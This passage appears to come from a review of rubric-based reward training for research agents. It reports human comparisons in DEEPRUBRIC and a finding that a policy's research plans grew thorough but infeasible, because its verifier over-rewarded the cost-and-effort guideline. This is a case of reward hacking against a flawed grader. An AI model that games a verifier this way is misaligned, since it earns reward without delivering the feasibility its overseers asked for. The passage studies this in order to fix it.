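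In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), people also preferred the reports of a research agent trained with rubrics whose criteria came from collected evidence. Three evaluators judged each of 30 blind comparisons, and the agent beat a similar one on all three qualities, most clearly on factual support. Like the test in *RARE*, this one compares two trained systems.

The experts found that even the research plans had become more thorough but less feasible, much as the medical answers had become more complete but less concise. Goel and colleagues found a likely cause by comparing marks on each of the seven guidelines. On cost and effort, the verifier's marks rose during training while Claude's fell. The rubric did ask for efficiency, so the verifier probably misjudged that guideline. The developer could have a stronger model check it and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.
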